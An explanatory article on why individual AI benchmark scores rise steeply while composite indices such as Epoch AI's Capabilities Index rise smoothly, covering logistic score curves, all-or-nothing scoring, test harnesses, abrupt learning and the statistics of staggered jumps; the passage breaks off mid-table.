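# How Abrupt Benchmark Gains Add Up to Smooth AI Capability Trends

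## Steep benchmark curves and the smooth index built from them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that gives each model a score between 0% and 100%. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress over time. Since about 2023, the best score on a single benchmark has often climbed from near zero to near the maximum within roughly a year. Over the same period, indices that combine many benchmarks into one number per model have risen at a fairly even pace. Single benchmarks therefore suggest that AI abilities arrive in leaps, while the indices suggest gradual progress, even though both are based on largely the same test results.

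FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. The technology outlet QbitAI reports that the best model solved about 5% of the problems at the benchmark's launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 98%. Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in June 2026, so the 2025 and 2026 scores do not come from exactly the same test. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. A leading model scored 3.0% in May 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% in December 2025, and another model scored 84.6% in February 2026. The December figure comes from OpenAI, as reported by Buntz in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (2025).

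The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, rose less abruptly over the same period. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. This is close to the longer trend of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI found by fitting a straight line to the record-setting models since September 2024. Its earlier analysis put the rate after April 2024 at about 15. The ECI is an open-ended scale rather than a percentage. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a 17-point gain is meaningful only in comparison with other gains.

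Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set the newest record with a score of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index, and Astra scores 169 under the new method. The trend line, which Epoch AI fitted before the change, reaches about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that interval, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point". A few days later, Tim H (2026) argued in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the recalculated values depend on how perfect scores are treated.

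A gain that spans most of a benchmark's scale can correspond to less than a year of typical progress on the index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4, while Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, reached 88% on the corrected problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In Epoch AI's published table, their ECI values are 150.0 and 162.5, a difference of 12.5 points, or about eleven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

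### Why researchers combine benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a benchmark can rank models only while their scores are in the middle of its range, because bad and terrible models both score near 0%, and good and excellent ones both score near 100%. Models improve quickly and soon leave that middle range, and a benchmark that separates them for only a year cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down over five years.

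A composite index works around this by combining each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Averaging the scores is the simplest method, but it works badly over long spans because models from 2023 and 2026 have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. The ECI instead uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the AI models tested on more than one, and then gives every AI model a single capability score, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met. Epoch AI introduced the index in October 2025, citing the saturation of individual benchmarks, and rates only models with at least four benchmark scores.

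Ho and colleagues concede that a single number over-simplifies what a model can do, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

Trend lines in this area usually follow the frontier, which is the best value any model has reached by a given date. A disappointing release leaves the frontier flat rather than lowering it, so the frontier looks somewhat tidier than the full list of model results.

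### The argument in steps

The usual explanation of how steep curves add up to a steady index runs like this:

1. A benchmark separates models only over a limited range of capability. Below that range every score is near zero, or near what guessing would earn, and above it every score is near the maximum.
2. Leading models pass through the range quickly, for reasons that lie partly in the tasks and partly in the scoring, so the best score plotted over several years looks like a step.
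3. The ranges of different benchmarks sit at different levels. At any given date some benchmarks are saturated, some are in mid-rise and some have barely moved.
4. As one benchmark flattens out, another begins to climb, and the total gain from one period to the next stays roughly the same.
5. A number that combines all of them therefore rises steadily.

The third step is easy to check with a single model release. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and the company's own benchmark scores for the "Thinking" version, which Buntz collected, ranged from 100% to about a third.

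| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 92.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | programming | 80.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 52.9% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | advanced mathematics | 40.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 34.5% |

A better model could not score higher on AIME 2025 and could gain very little on GPQA Diamond. Nearly all the room for improvement was on the tests in the lower half of the table, which could distinguish few models from each other a year or two earlier.

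The benchmarks are staggered partly because people write new ones when the old ones saturate, and aim them at what current models get wrong. If they stopped, a plain average of the existing benchmarks would flatten out no matter how fast the models improved.

The fourth step also assumes that the rises do not all come at once. A composite mostly smooths out a sudden gain on one benchmark that the others do not share (a separate jump), but a sudden gain on many benchmarks at the same time (a common jump) remains visible because there are no flat scores to average it against. A new training method that carried models across several benchmarks' ranges within a month would raise the composite that month too.

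People draw two conclusions from the argument, often without distinguishing them. The first is that ability grows gradually, and a benchmark rises suddenly only because it measures a narrow range of ability. The second is that particular skills do appear suddenly, and the index looks smooth because they appear on different dates. We cannot tell which is right from the smooth index by itself, since either one slowly growing ability or a series of unrelated jumps spread over time would produce it. Both could also be true, since general ability might grow gradually while a skill that matters a great deal to some people appears between one release and the next.

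Robot control may be such a skill. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The gain was smaller on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, where the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. The RoboDojo gain would add about 0.9 of a percentage point to a plain average of 41 benchmarks, but it would be the main news of the release for a company that builds robots.

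### An early version from 2022

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described abrupt gains alongside a smooth overall trend before the composite indices existed. Their 2022 paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, appeared when GPT-3 was still a leading model. The smooth trend was in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text across a very broad sample. Loss falls along a predictable curve as developers increase model size, training data and training computation, a pattern described by scaling laws. As loss falls, performance on many tasks tends to improve on average. Ganguli and colleagues called the combination of these two trends smooth general capability scaling.

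They also described what they called abrupt specific capability scaling, and their best-known example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. In another of their examples, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, at every size below 6 billion parameters, and the full 280-billion-parameter model reached 60%. In a third, a family of Google models that write code, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as size roughly doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

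Ganguli and colleagues used the weather to explain how abrupt gains on single tasks could coexist with smooth general scaling. A single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average because individual data points vary more than broad averages do. They argued that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might output, so it can change quickly while the whole changes slowly. In a footnote, they added that smooth general scaling does not imply smooth scaling on any particular task. They did not claim to know when or why the abrupt gains occur.

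The comparison carries over to today's indices only in part. In 2022 the smooth curve showed prediction error against model size, whereas today's indices combine benchmark scores and track them over time. The weather analogy also works best when the parts vary separately, as warm and cool days do within one summer. MMLU doesn't fit it well, because the test already averages over 57 subjects, from law to physics, and Gopher's score still jumped.

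### What counts as smooth

Whether the addition result is a jump depends on which model sizes were tested and how gains are measured. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so accuracy may have risen gradually from 8% to 80% across that more than thirteenfold gap. In percentage points, the last gain (72) is about ten times the one before it (a little over 7). As ratios, the two gains are similar, because accuracy grew more than eightfold and then tenfold.

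A claim that a record is smooth can be checked only if it specifies a time step, a scale, and a period. One workable rule is to compare the frontier's largest gain in any time step with its average gain per step over the period. If the largest gain is no more than twice the average, the record is smooth at that step and on that scale. Any gain above that limit is a jump. The factor of two is arbitrary, but it should be fixed in advance so that nobody can choose it to get the result they want.

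In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, the ECI frontier rose by 25.8 points between 12 September 2024 and 12 June 2026. Over successive three-month intervals it gained 0, 6.0, 4.8, 2.5, 5.1, 3.5 and 3.9 points. The average was 3.7, and the largest gain was 1.6 times that. The index is smooth at this scale but not from month to month. The frontier did not move in ten of the 21 months, and the second interval's entire 6.0-point gain, nearly five times the monthly average, came in the month OpenAI released o1. Because new models come out on particular days, every frontier rises in jumps when measured over short enough intervals.

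A benchmark's rise looks less abrupt on a chart that covers a shorter period. During its nine-month rise, the leading score on ARC-AGI-2 gained about 9 percentage points a month, with GPT-5.2 Pro's score partway up. That rise looks almost vertical on a chart of several years, but would look like a gradual slope on a chart of those nine months alone.

The conclusion about the ECI applies to progress as measured on the index's own scale. Epoch AI intends that scale to be linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If points at the top of the scale were harder to earn than points lower down, equal steps on the chart would represent unequal amounts of progress.

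A smooth trend can still change pace. Epoch AI puts the rate of improvement at 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 for models with it. This training, which arrived in September 2024, teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the change in pace to April 2024 and found growth about 90% faster afterwards. When it compared four measures of capability, three showed an acceleration. An acceleration changes how fast the level rises, unlike a jump, which is a sudden change in the level itself. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 gained its 5-point lead over Astra in a little over two months. That lead is about 1.4 times the average three-month gain, which is faster than the trend but not a jump by the rule above.

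## Why a single benchmark rises so steeply

A benchmark's scores follow an S-shaped curve as model capability increases, and the benchmark distinguishes between models only in the steep middle of that curve. The record score rises faster over time when the steep part covers a narrower range of capability or when the leading models improve faster.

### The score curve and its width

The ECI assumes a logistic curve as its link function, which turns the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* the curve has this form:

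score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability score, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues arrived at this shape by assuming that a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability unless the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for it, and that the transitions between those conditions are gradual. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as 0%, according to its *Included benchmarks*.

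Turning the formula round gives the width of the steep part:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = a(C − D)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, the natural logarithm of the ratio of success to failure. A score of 10% has log-odds of −ln 9, or about −2.2, and a score of 90% has log-odds of +2.2. Getting from one to the other takes 2 ln 9 = 4.39 units of log-odds, and each unit takes 1/a points of capability. So:

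10–90 width = 2 ln 9 / a ≈ 4.39 / a

Dividing the width by the frontier's yearly gain in capability gives the number of years the rise takes. Epoch AI's example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 ECI points. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08, and a benchmark that Epoch AI labels ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Their 10–90 widths are about 55 and 21 points. At the frontier's usual gain of 14 points a year, the leading models would need almost four years to go from 10% to 90% on WeirdML and about a year and a half on ARC-AGI.

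The curve is steepest at its midpoint, where one more point of capability adds a/4 to the score, or about 5 percentage points for ARC-AGI. Once a model scores 95%, another point of capability adds only about 1 percentage point.

A steep rise is also hard to predict. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Such a benchmark can seem further from being solved than it is until shortly before the record score starts to rise steeply.

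### A rough width for ARC-AGI-2

The record score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 84.6% in nine months. In log-odds, that is a rise from −3.5 to +1.7, or 5.2 units. The frontier ECI rose by about 8.5 points over the same period, so the slope is about 0.6 log-odds units per ECI point. At that slope, a score rises from 10% to 90% over about 7 ECI points (the 10–90 width). The frontier would gain those 7 points in half a year at 14 points a year, or in seven to eight months at the slower pace of those nine months.

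This estimate is crude because different systems set the two records, and either may have been better or worse at abstract puzzles than its general level would suggest. The starting score also lies on the flat part of the curve, where small differences in score are large differences in log-odds. If the first record had been 5% instead of 3%, the slope would be 0.55 and the width 8 points.

Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark in the index, using the scores of all the models it has results for. The slope of 0.21 in its worked example appears to come from the first version of the ARC puzzles, so it is only a rough guide to the second. With that slope, a gain of 8.5 ECI points would have raised a score of 3% to about 16%. Either the second version's curve is about three times as steep, or the record-holders improved much faster at these puzzles than they did in general.

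### Tasks of similar difficulty

Suppose a model solves every task below its capability and fails every task above it. Its score is then the share of tasks below its capability, and the 10–90 width is the gap in difficulty between the easiest tenth of tasks and the hardest tenth. If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly over 10 ECI points, a 10-point gain can raise a model's score from 0% to 100%. If they are spread evenly over 60 points, the same gain adds about 17 percentage points.

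Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. But the slope comes from fitting the scores, not from measuring the difficulty of each task, so a steep slope could also have one of the other causes below.

Benchmark designers try to include tasks of varied difficulty. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a new set of tasks meant to measure ability more finely than the benchmark's first version, along with extensive tests on people. Tasks that vary widely in difficulty for people may still be about equally hard for models, particularly if they all require one skill the models lack. The results on ARC-AGI-3, a successor made of small unfamiliar games, somewhat fit this pattern. Before its launch, the organisers expected that a model might solve a game and still need far more moves than a person. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra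 on ARC-AGI-3*, leading models were closer to all-or-nothing, in that once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

### Tasks with many steps

A task may require many steps that all have to go right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. On a 50-step task, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the model's success rate from 0.5% to 61%.

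| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% | about 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

How abruptly the score rises depends on how the per-step accuracy, p, improves. To go from 10% to 90% on the 50-step task, a model has to raise p from 95.5% to 99.8%. If p grew by one percentage point a month, that would take little more than four months. Accuracy rarely grows so evenly near the top, though, because this gain requires the model to cut its per-step error rate by a factor of about 21.

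If p instead follows its own logistic curve with slope a, the 10–90 width is 4.4/a for a single step and 3.1/a for the 50-step task, so the rise is only about 30% narrower. The larger effect is a delay, with the midpoint of the 50-step curve 4.3/a further up the capability scale. On this assumption, long tasks mainly add a long flat stretch before the rise, which makes the rise look more sudden than it is.

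A benchmark that mixes short and long tasks also rises more gradually than one whose tasks are all about the same length. At 99% per step, a model solves nearly all of the 5-step tasks in the table and almost none of the 500-step ones.

Steps are rarely independent. A model may notice an error and correct it, or an early misunderstanding may ruin everything that follows. But the formula still gives the right general pattern in at least one simple case. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic and found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^n predicts.

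### All-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In response, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps in ability come from the choice of scoring rule.

In their account, as a model grows and its prediction error falls, its chance of getting each token (a short chunk of text, such as a digit) right rises smoothly. If only a perfect answer counts, the chance of success is the chance of getting each token right, raised to the power of the answer's length. When a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its share of perfect five-digit answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while its average number of correct digits rises in equal steps, from 2.5 to 3.5 to 4.5.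 The arithmetic is the same as for many-step tasks, but here the scoring rule creates the all-or-nothing condition. A program with one wrong line may be useless, but a sum with one wrong digit is still partly right.

In a test of the argument, four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped with model size. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly.

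A small test can also make a weak ability look like no ability. A model that gets 0.5% of questions right will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about 61% of the time. With more questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance on both tasks, even when only perfect answers counted.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for jumps in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Its creators had defined two measures of how a score changes with model size, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate. Both start from I, the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. They divide I by the typical step between one model size and the next:

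linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

One large jump raises the mean a great deal but barely affects the median, so it lowers linearity and raises breakthroughness. Two made-up sets of scores illustrate this.

| Scores at five model sizes (%) | I | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 40 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
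| 10, 11, 12, 13, 50 | 40 | 2.2 | 40 |

Breakthroughness depends heavily on the small steps between scores. If the first four scores in the second row were 10, 10.5, 11 and 11.5, the measure would double to 80, though the jump would hardly change. If all four were zero, the measure would be undefined. Both measures use model size only to order the scores, so a large gap between two sizes, such as between GPT-3's two largest versions, can look like a jump in ability.

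Using breakthroughness, Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a list Jason Wei had compiled by hand. One requires the output to match the target exactly. The other gives full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and zero otherwise. With two options, a rise in that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to full marks. The Brier score, which for such a question is the squared gap between the probability and 1, changes only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to Google's LaMDA models, the jumps they had identified disappeared.

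The 92% figure is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because it partly reflects how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also limited their conclusion, saying that some claimed emergent abilities were probably mirages but that their paper did not show that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He also pointed to tasks where performance still jumps under softer scoring, including one involving the phonetic alphabet where even the prediction error bends sharply. He had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth measure could predict when the exact-match score would start to rise sharply, which is what a forecaster would need it to do.

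Wei's first point does not undermine the explanation of steep curves. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 mark answers as right or wrong. Whether or not that is the best way to mark them, it can make scores rise steeply for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave. Wei's phonetic example is a more serious objection because it suggests that scoring cannot account for every jump.

Sparse sampling accounts for some of the other abrupt gains. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. They picked out six tasks on which the finished models improved suddenly with size, then tested copies saved at intervals during training, which gave them many more points on the curve. Accuracy on the six tasks rose smoothly during training, though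 with a lot of scatter. They did not change the scoring rule to get this result.

### Changes in the test conditions

A score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of ARC-AGI-3 games. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

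The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, and its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the other harness.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when the researchers kept its reasoning and condensed its history. Under the official harness, it had to work out each game from scratch after every move. OpenAI has an interest in the set-up that gives higher scores, but it also trains and sells its models with those features switched on.

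A change of harness can look like a leap between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% to scores from two different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra got 62.7%. The gain on that harness is still large, at 3.0 units of log-odds, but comparing scores across harnesses raises it to 9.4.

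The ECI does not include ARC-AGI-3. For the benchmarks it does include, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort. This makes a model less likely to look weak because of one poor setting, but it also allows a better set-up to raise a score with no change in the model.

### Learning that is itself abrupt

In the explanations so far, a model can improve gradually while its score jumps. Models may also learn some skills suddenly. Zhao and colleagues looked for this by training the same model many times, each time from random starting values that depend on a number called the seed. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they don't see how much of a result is due to the seed.

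Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. A researcher who followed a single seed across sizes might see a jump or a steady climb, depending on which group each run fell into.

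The average over all the runs rose much more smoothly. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the share of successful runs grows from 40% to 60% as the models get larger. The most common result jumps from 5% to 90%, while the average goes from 39% to 56%. Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern in their data. They also found one real threshold, at three layers or two attention heads (parallel processing units) per layer, where successful runs abruptly appeared. The typical run succeeded only at larger sizes.

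The runs still fell into two groups when the measure was the model's prediction error on the worst digit of each answer instead of the number of perfect answers. This error can change only gradually as the model's predictions change, so the mirage argument, which attributes sudden gains to strict scoring, explains the split less well than it explains a jump in accuracy alone.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained 80 copies of the 500-million-parameter version on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format, and another scored 25% (the level of guessing)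 or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about 25% or higher every time. The results still fell into more than one group under softer scoring.

MMLU's uniform format may help explain Gopher's jump on the benchmark. Every question is multiple choice, and a model that cannot handle that format fails in all subjects at once.

The experiments show that abrupt learning happens in small networks and in partly reset language models. We do not know whether it caused any of the steep rises of 2025 and 2026, because developers do not publish how much results vary across 80 training runs of the same frontier model.

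### Training aimed at the test

The Qwen experiment also shows how much a developer can change a score by choosing the training data. Most of the 80 copies scored near 0% when MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, but all of them scored at about the level of guessing or above when the share was more than 20%, even though the model was the same size throughout.

Developers have reasons to optimise their models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI lists this as a weakness of its own index, which can overestimate models optimised in this way. Ho and colleagues found weak signs of specialisation in the differences between actual and predicted scores. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended the other way. A company that works on a neglected skill can improve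 a model at that skill, and produce a steep rise on one benchmark within a single release, without improving the model much elsewhere.

### What a steep rise implies about the model

Steady improvement in a model is enough to produce a steep curve when the tasks are similar in difficulty, when they have many steps, or when the scoring gives no partial credit. The model at the top of the curve may then differ only moderately from the one at the bottom, and a finer measurement would show intermediate stages. In abrupt learning, the model itself suddenly gains a skill, so the jump should remain even under scoring that gives partial credit. Both causes produce much the same benchmark curve, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as partial-credit scores, results from intermediate models, or repeated training runs.

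## How adding steep curves produces a smooth line

When a model's score on one of 40 equally weighted benchmarks jumps from 0% to 100%, its average score rises by only 2.5 percentage points. But if all 40 jumps happened in the same month, the average would still rise from 0% to 100% in that month. The smoothness of the average therefore depends mostly on when the jumps happen, and also on whether the benchmarks are weighted equally.

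The calculations in this section use the plain average so that readers can check them by hand. They apply only roughly to the ECI, because Epoch AI fits it instead of averaging scores.

### Evenly staggered benchmarks

Suppose five benchmarks each have a 10–90 width of 10 capability points, and their difficulties are 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150. The logistic curve gives these scores as a model's capability rises:

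| Capability | Benchmark at 110 | at 120 | at 130 | at 140 | at 150 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 99% | 50% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 125 | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 130 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 1% | 0% | 50% |
| 135 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| 140 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 50% | 1% | 70% |

The middle benchmark goes from 1% to 99% while the average rises by exactly 10 points per row. Between rows, the average deviates from a straight line by at most about 0.6 points.

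How smoothly the total rises depends on the gap between neighbouring difficulties relative to the 10–90 width. A logistic curve with slope a rises at a rate of a × p × (1 − p) when the score is p. In the table, where the gap equals the width, a model whose capability matches one benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, about 99% on the next easier one and about 1% on the next harder one, and the three rates add up to 0.274a. Halfway between two difficulties, the model scores 90% on one benchmark and 10% on the other, and the rates add up to only 0.183a, including a little from benchmarks further away. The total gains one full benchmark for every 4.39/a points of capability, so its mean rate is 0.228a, and the actual rate stays within about 20% of that.

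The same calculation for narrower and wider gaps gives:

| Gap between difficulties | Slowest growth (mean = 1) | Fastest growth (mean = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the 10–90 width | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| Equal to the width | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Twice the width | 0.21 | 2.20 |

When the benchmarks are spaced half a curve's width apart, the variation in the average's growth is far too small to see on a chart. The benchmarks rise almost one at a time if the spacing is twice the width. The average then slows to about a fifth of its mean rate when one benchmark is nearly finished and the next has barely started, before speeding up to more than twice the mean.

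The frontier crosses the width of ARC-AGI-2's curve in about half a year. If a set of benchmarks were all this steep, and the frontier reached the midpoint of a new one every three months, growth would be almost perfectly even. If it reached a new midpoint only once a year, growth would alternately surge and stall.

Even when an average grows in surges and stalls, its chart can look smooth. If 40 benchmarks each jumped instantly from 0% to 100%, at equal intervals, their average would rise in 2.5-point steps but never be more than 1.25 points from a straight line. The surges and stalls would be obvious on a chart of growth rates, but hard to see on a chart of the average that runs from 0% to 100%.

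The line is straight only in the middle. The average curves upward as scores on the first benchmarks start to rise, and it flattens as the last benchmarks saturate. Adding new benchmarks keeps it from flattening, but it can also lower the average when no model has got worse. For example, if the average across forty benchmarks is 50%, adding one with a score of 0% lowers it to 48.8%.

Unevenly spaced difficulties also distort the line. If ten of the 40 benchmarks had nearly the same difficulty, those ten would add most of their 25 points to the average while the models passed through that narrow range. A reader might mistake this jump for a breakthrough, even though capability had grown at its usual pace.

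Staggered benchmarks do not explain why capability itself would grow steadily. In the five-benchmark example, a sudden 10-point gain in capability would raise the average by 20 points just as suddenly.

### Jumps at random dates

An average can also rise fairly evenly when no underlying capability is growing steadily. Suppose there are 40 unrelated benchmarks. Each one's score jumps from 0% to 100% within a single quarter, at a random time over five years.

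Each of the 40 benchmarks has a one-in-twenty chance of jumping in any quarter, so two jump per quarter on average. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around that mean, is √(40 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 1.4 jumps. Each jump raises the average score by 2.5 points, so the score rises by a mean of 5 points a quarter, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points.

The record is still quite uneven. About 13% of quarters contain no jump, so a typical five-year record has two or three flat quarters. It also has about one with five or more jumps, which raise the average by at least 12.5 points. If a record counts as smooth when no gain is larger than twice the mean, the random record meets this standard if no quarter contains more than four jumps. Roughly three in ten five-year records do, and with 100 benchmarks about four in five do.

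Small differences between quarters can also accumulate. Halfway through the five years, the average should be 50%, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If more jumps than expected come early, the average stays above the line until a slower period brings it back.

Statisticians know the size of the greatest departure from the line through the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample with the distribution expected of it. For N independent dates spread evenly over a period, the greatest departure averages:

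√(π/2) × ln 2 / √N ≈ 0.87 / √N

The departure from the smooth line is about 14 percentage points for 40 benchmarks and 3 for 1,000. It shrinks with the square root of the number of benchmarks, so halving it takes four times as many.

If each benchmark took a year to rise instead of a quarter, the standard deviation of the quarterly gains would fall from 3.4 to about 1.6 points. But the line's longer-run departures from a straight path would shrink much less, because they come from the dates of the rises and hardly depend on how long each rise takes.

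The expected path of a benchmark average can differ from the path it actually takes. If each benchmark jumps from 0% to 100% at a random date over five years, the expected path is a straight line for any number of benchmarks, even one. A single benchmark's expected score rises by 5 points every quarter, although its real score stays at 0% until the jump and is 100% afterwards. A forecaster can therefore draw a smooth line for progress that will come in a single jump, because the line reflects uncertainty about the date.

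The ECI's recent record is not clearly smoother than forty random jumps would be. The standard deviation of its seven three-month gains between September 2024 and June 2026 was about 2.0 points, or 0.54 of their mean, compared with a ratio of 0.69 for the forty random jumps. At the ends of those intervals, the frontier was at most 3.7 points, or 14% of the total rise, away from a straight line between its first and last values. Seven intervals are far too few to establish that independent jumps produced the index's rise, and also too few to rule it out.

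If the line deviates from straight by much less than 0.87/√N, it needs another explanation. N may be larger than the number of benchmarks, because each benchmark contains many tasks, and each task would count as a separate small jump if models learned them at unrelated times. This can't explain much when a benchmark rises steeply, because models then start to solve most of its tasks at about the same time. The dates of the jumps may also be more evenly spaced than chance would make them, either because one steadily growing capability raises scores on each benchmark in turn or because people keep writing new tests just beyond the reach of current models.

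### Jumps that come together

Random dates are independent, so one benchmark's jump doesn't help predict when the others will rise. When several benchmarks jump together, their dates are no longer independent. Correlation measures how much two benchmarks' gains tend to coincide. It is 1 when the gains always move together, 0 when they have no relation, and negative when one benchmark tends to rise while the other does not.

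Let s be the standard deviation of a single benchmark's gain in a quarter, and r the correlation between the gains of any two benchmarks. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation. Adding up N gains produces N variances of s² and N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of benchmarks. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average's gain:

variance = s² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r]

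As N grows, the 1/N term approaches zero and the variance approaches s²r. Adding benchmarks therefore reduces the variation specific to each one but leaves the variation they share almost unchanged.

In the five-year example, s is 21.8 points. The table gives the standard deviation of the average's quarterly gain, in percentage points, for different numbers of benchmarks and different correlations.

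| Number of benchmarks | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
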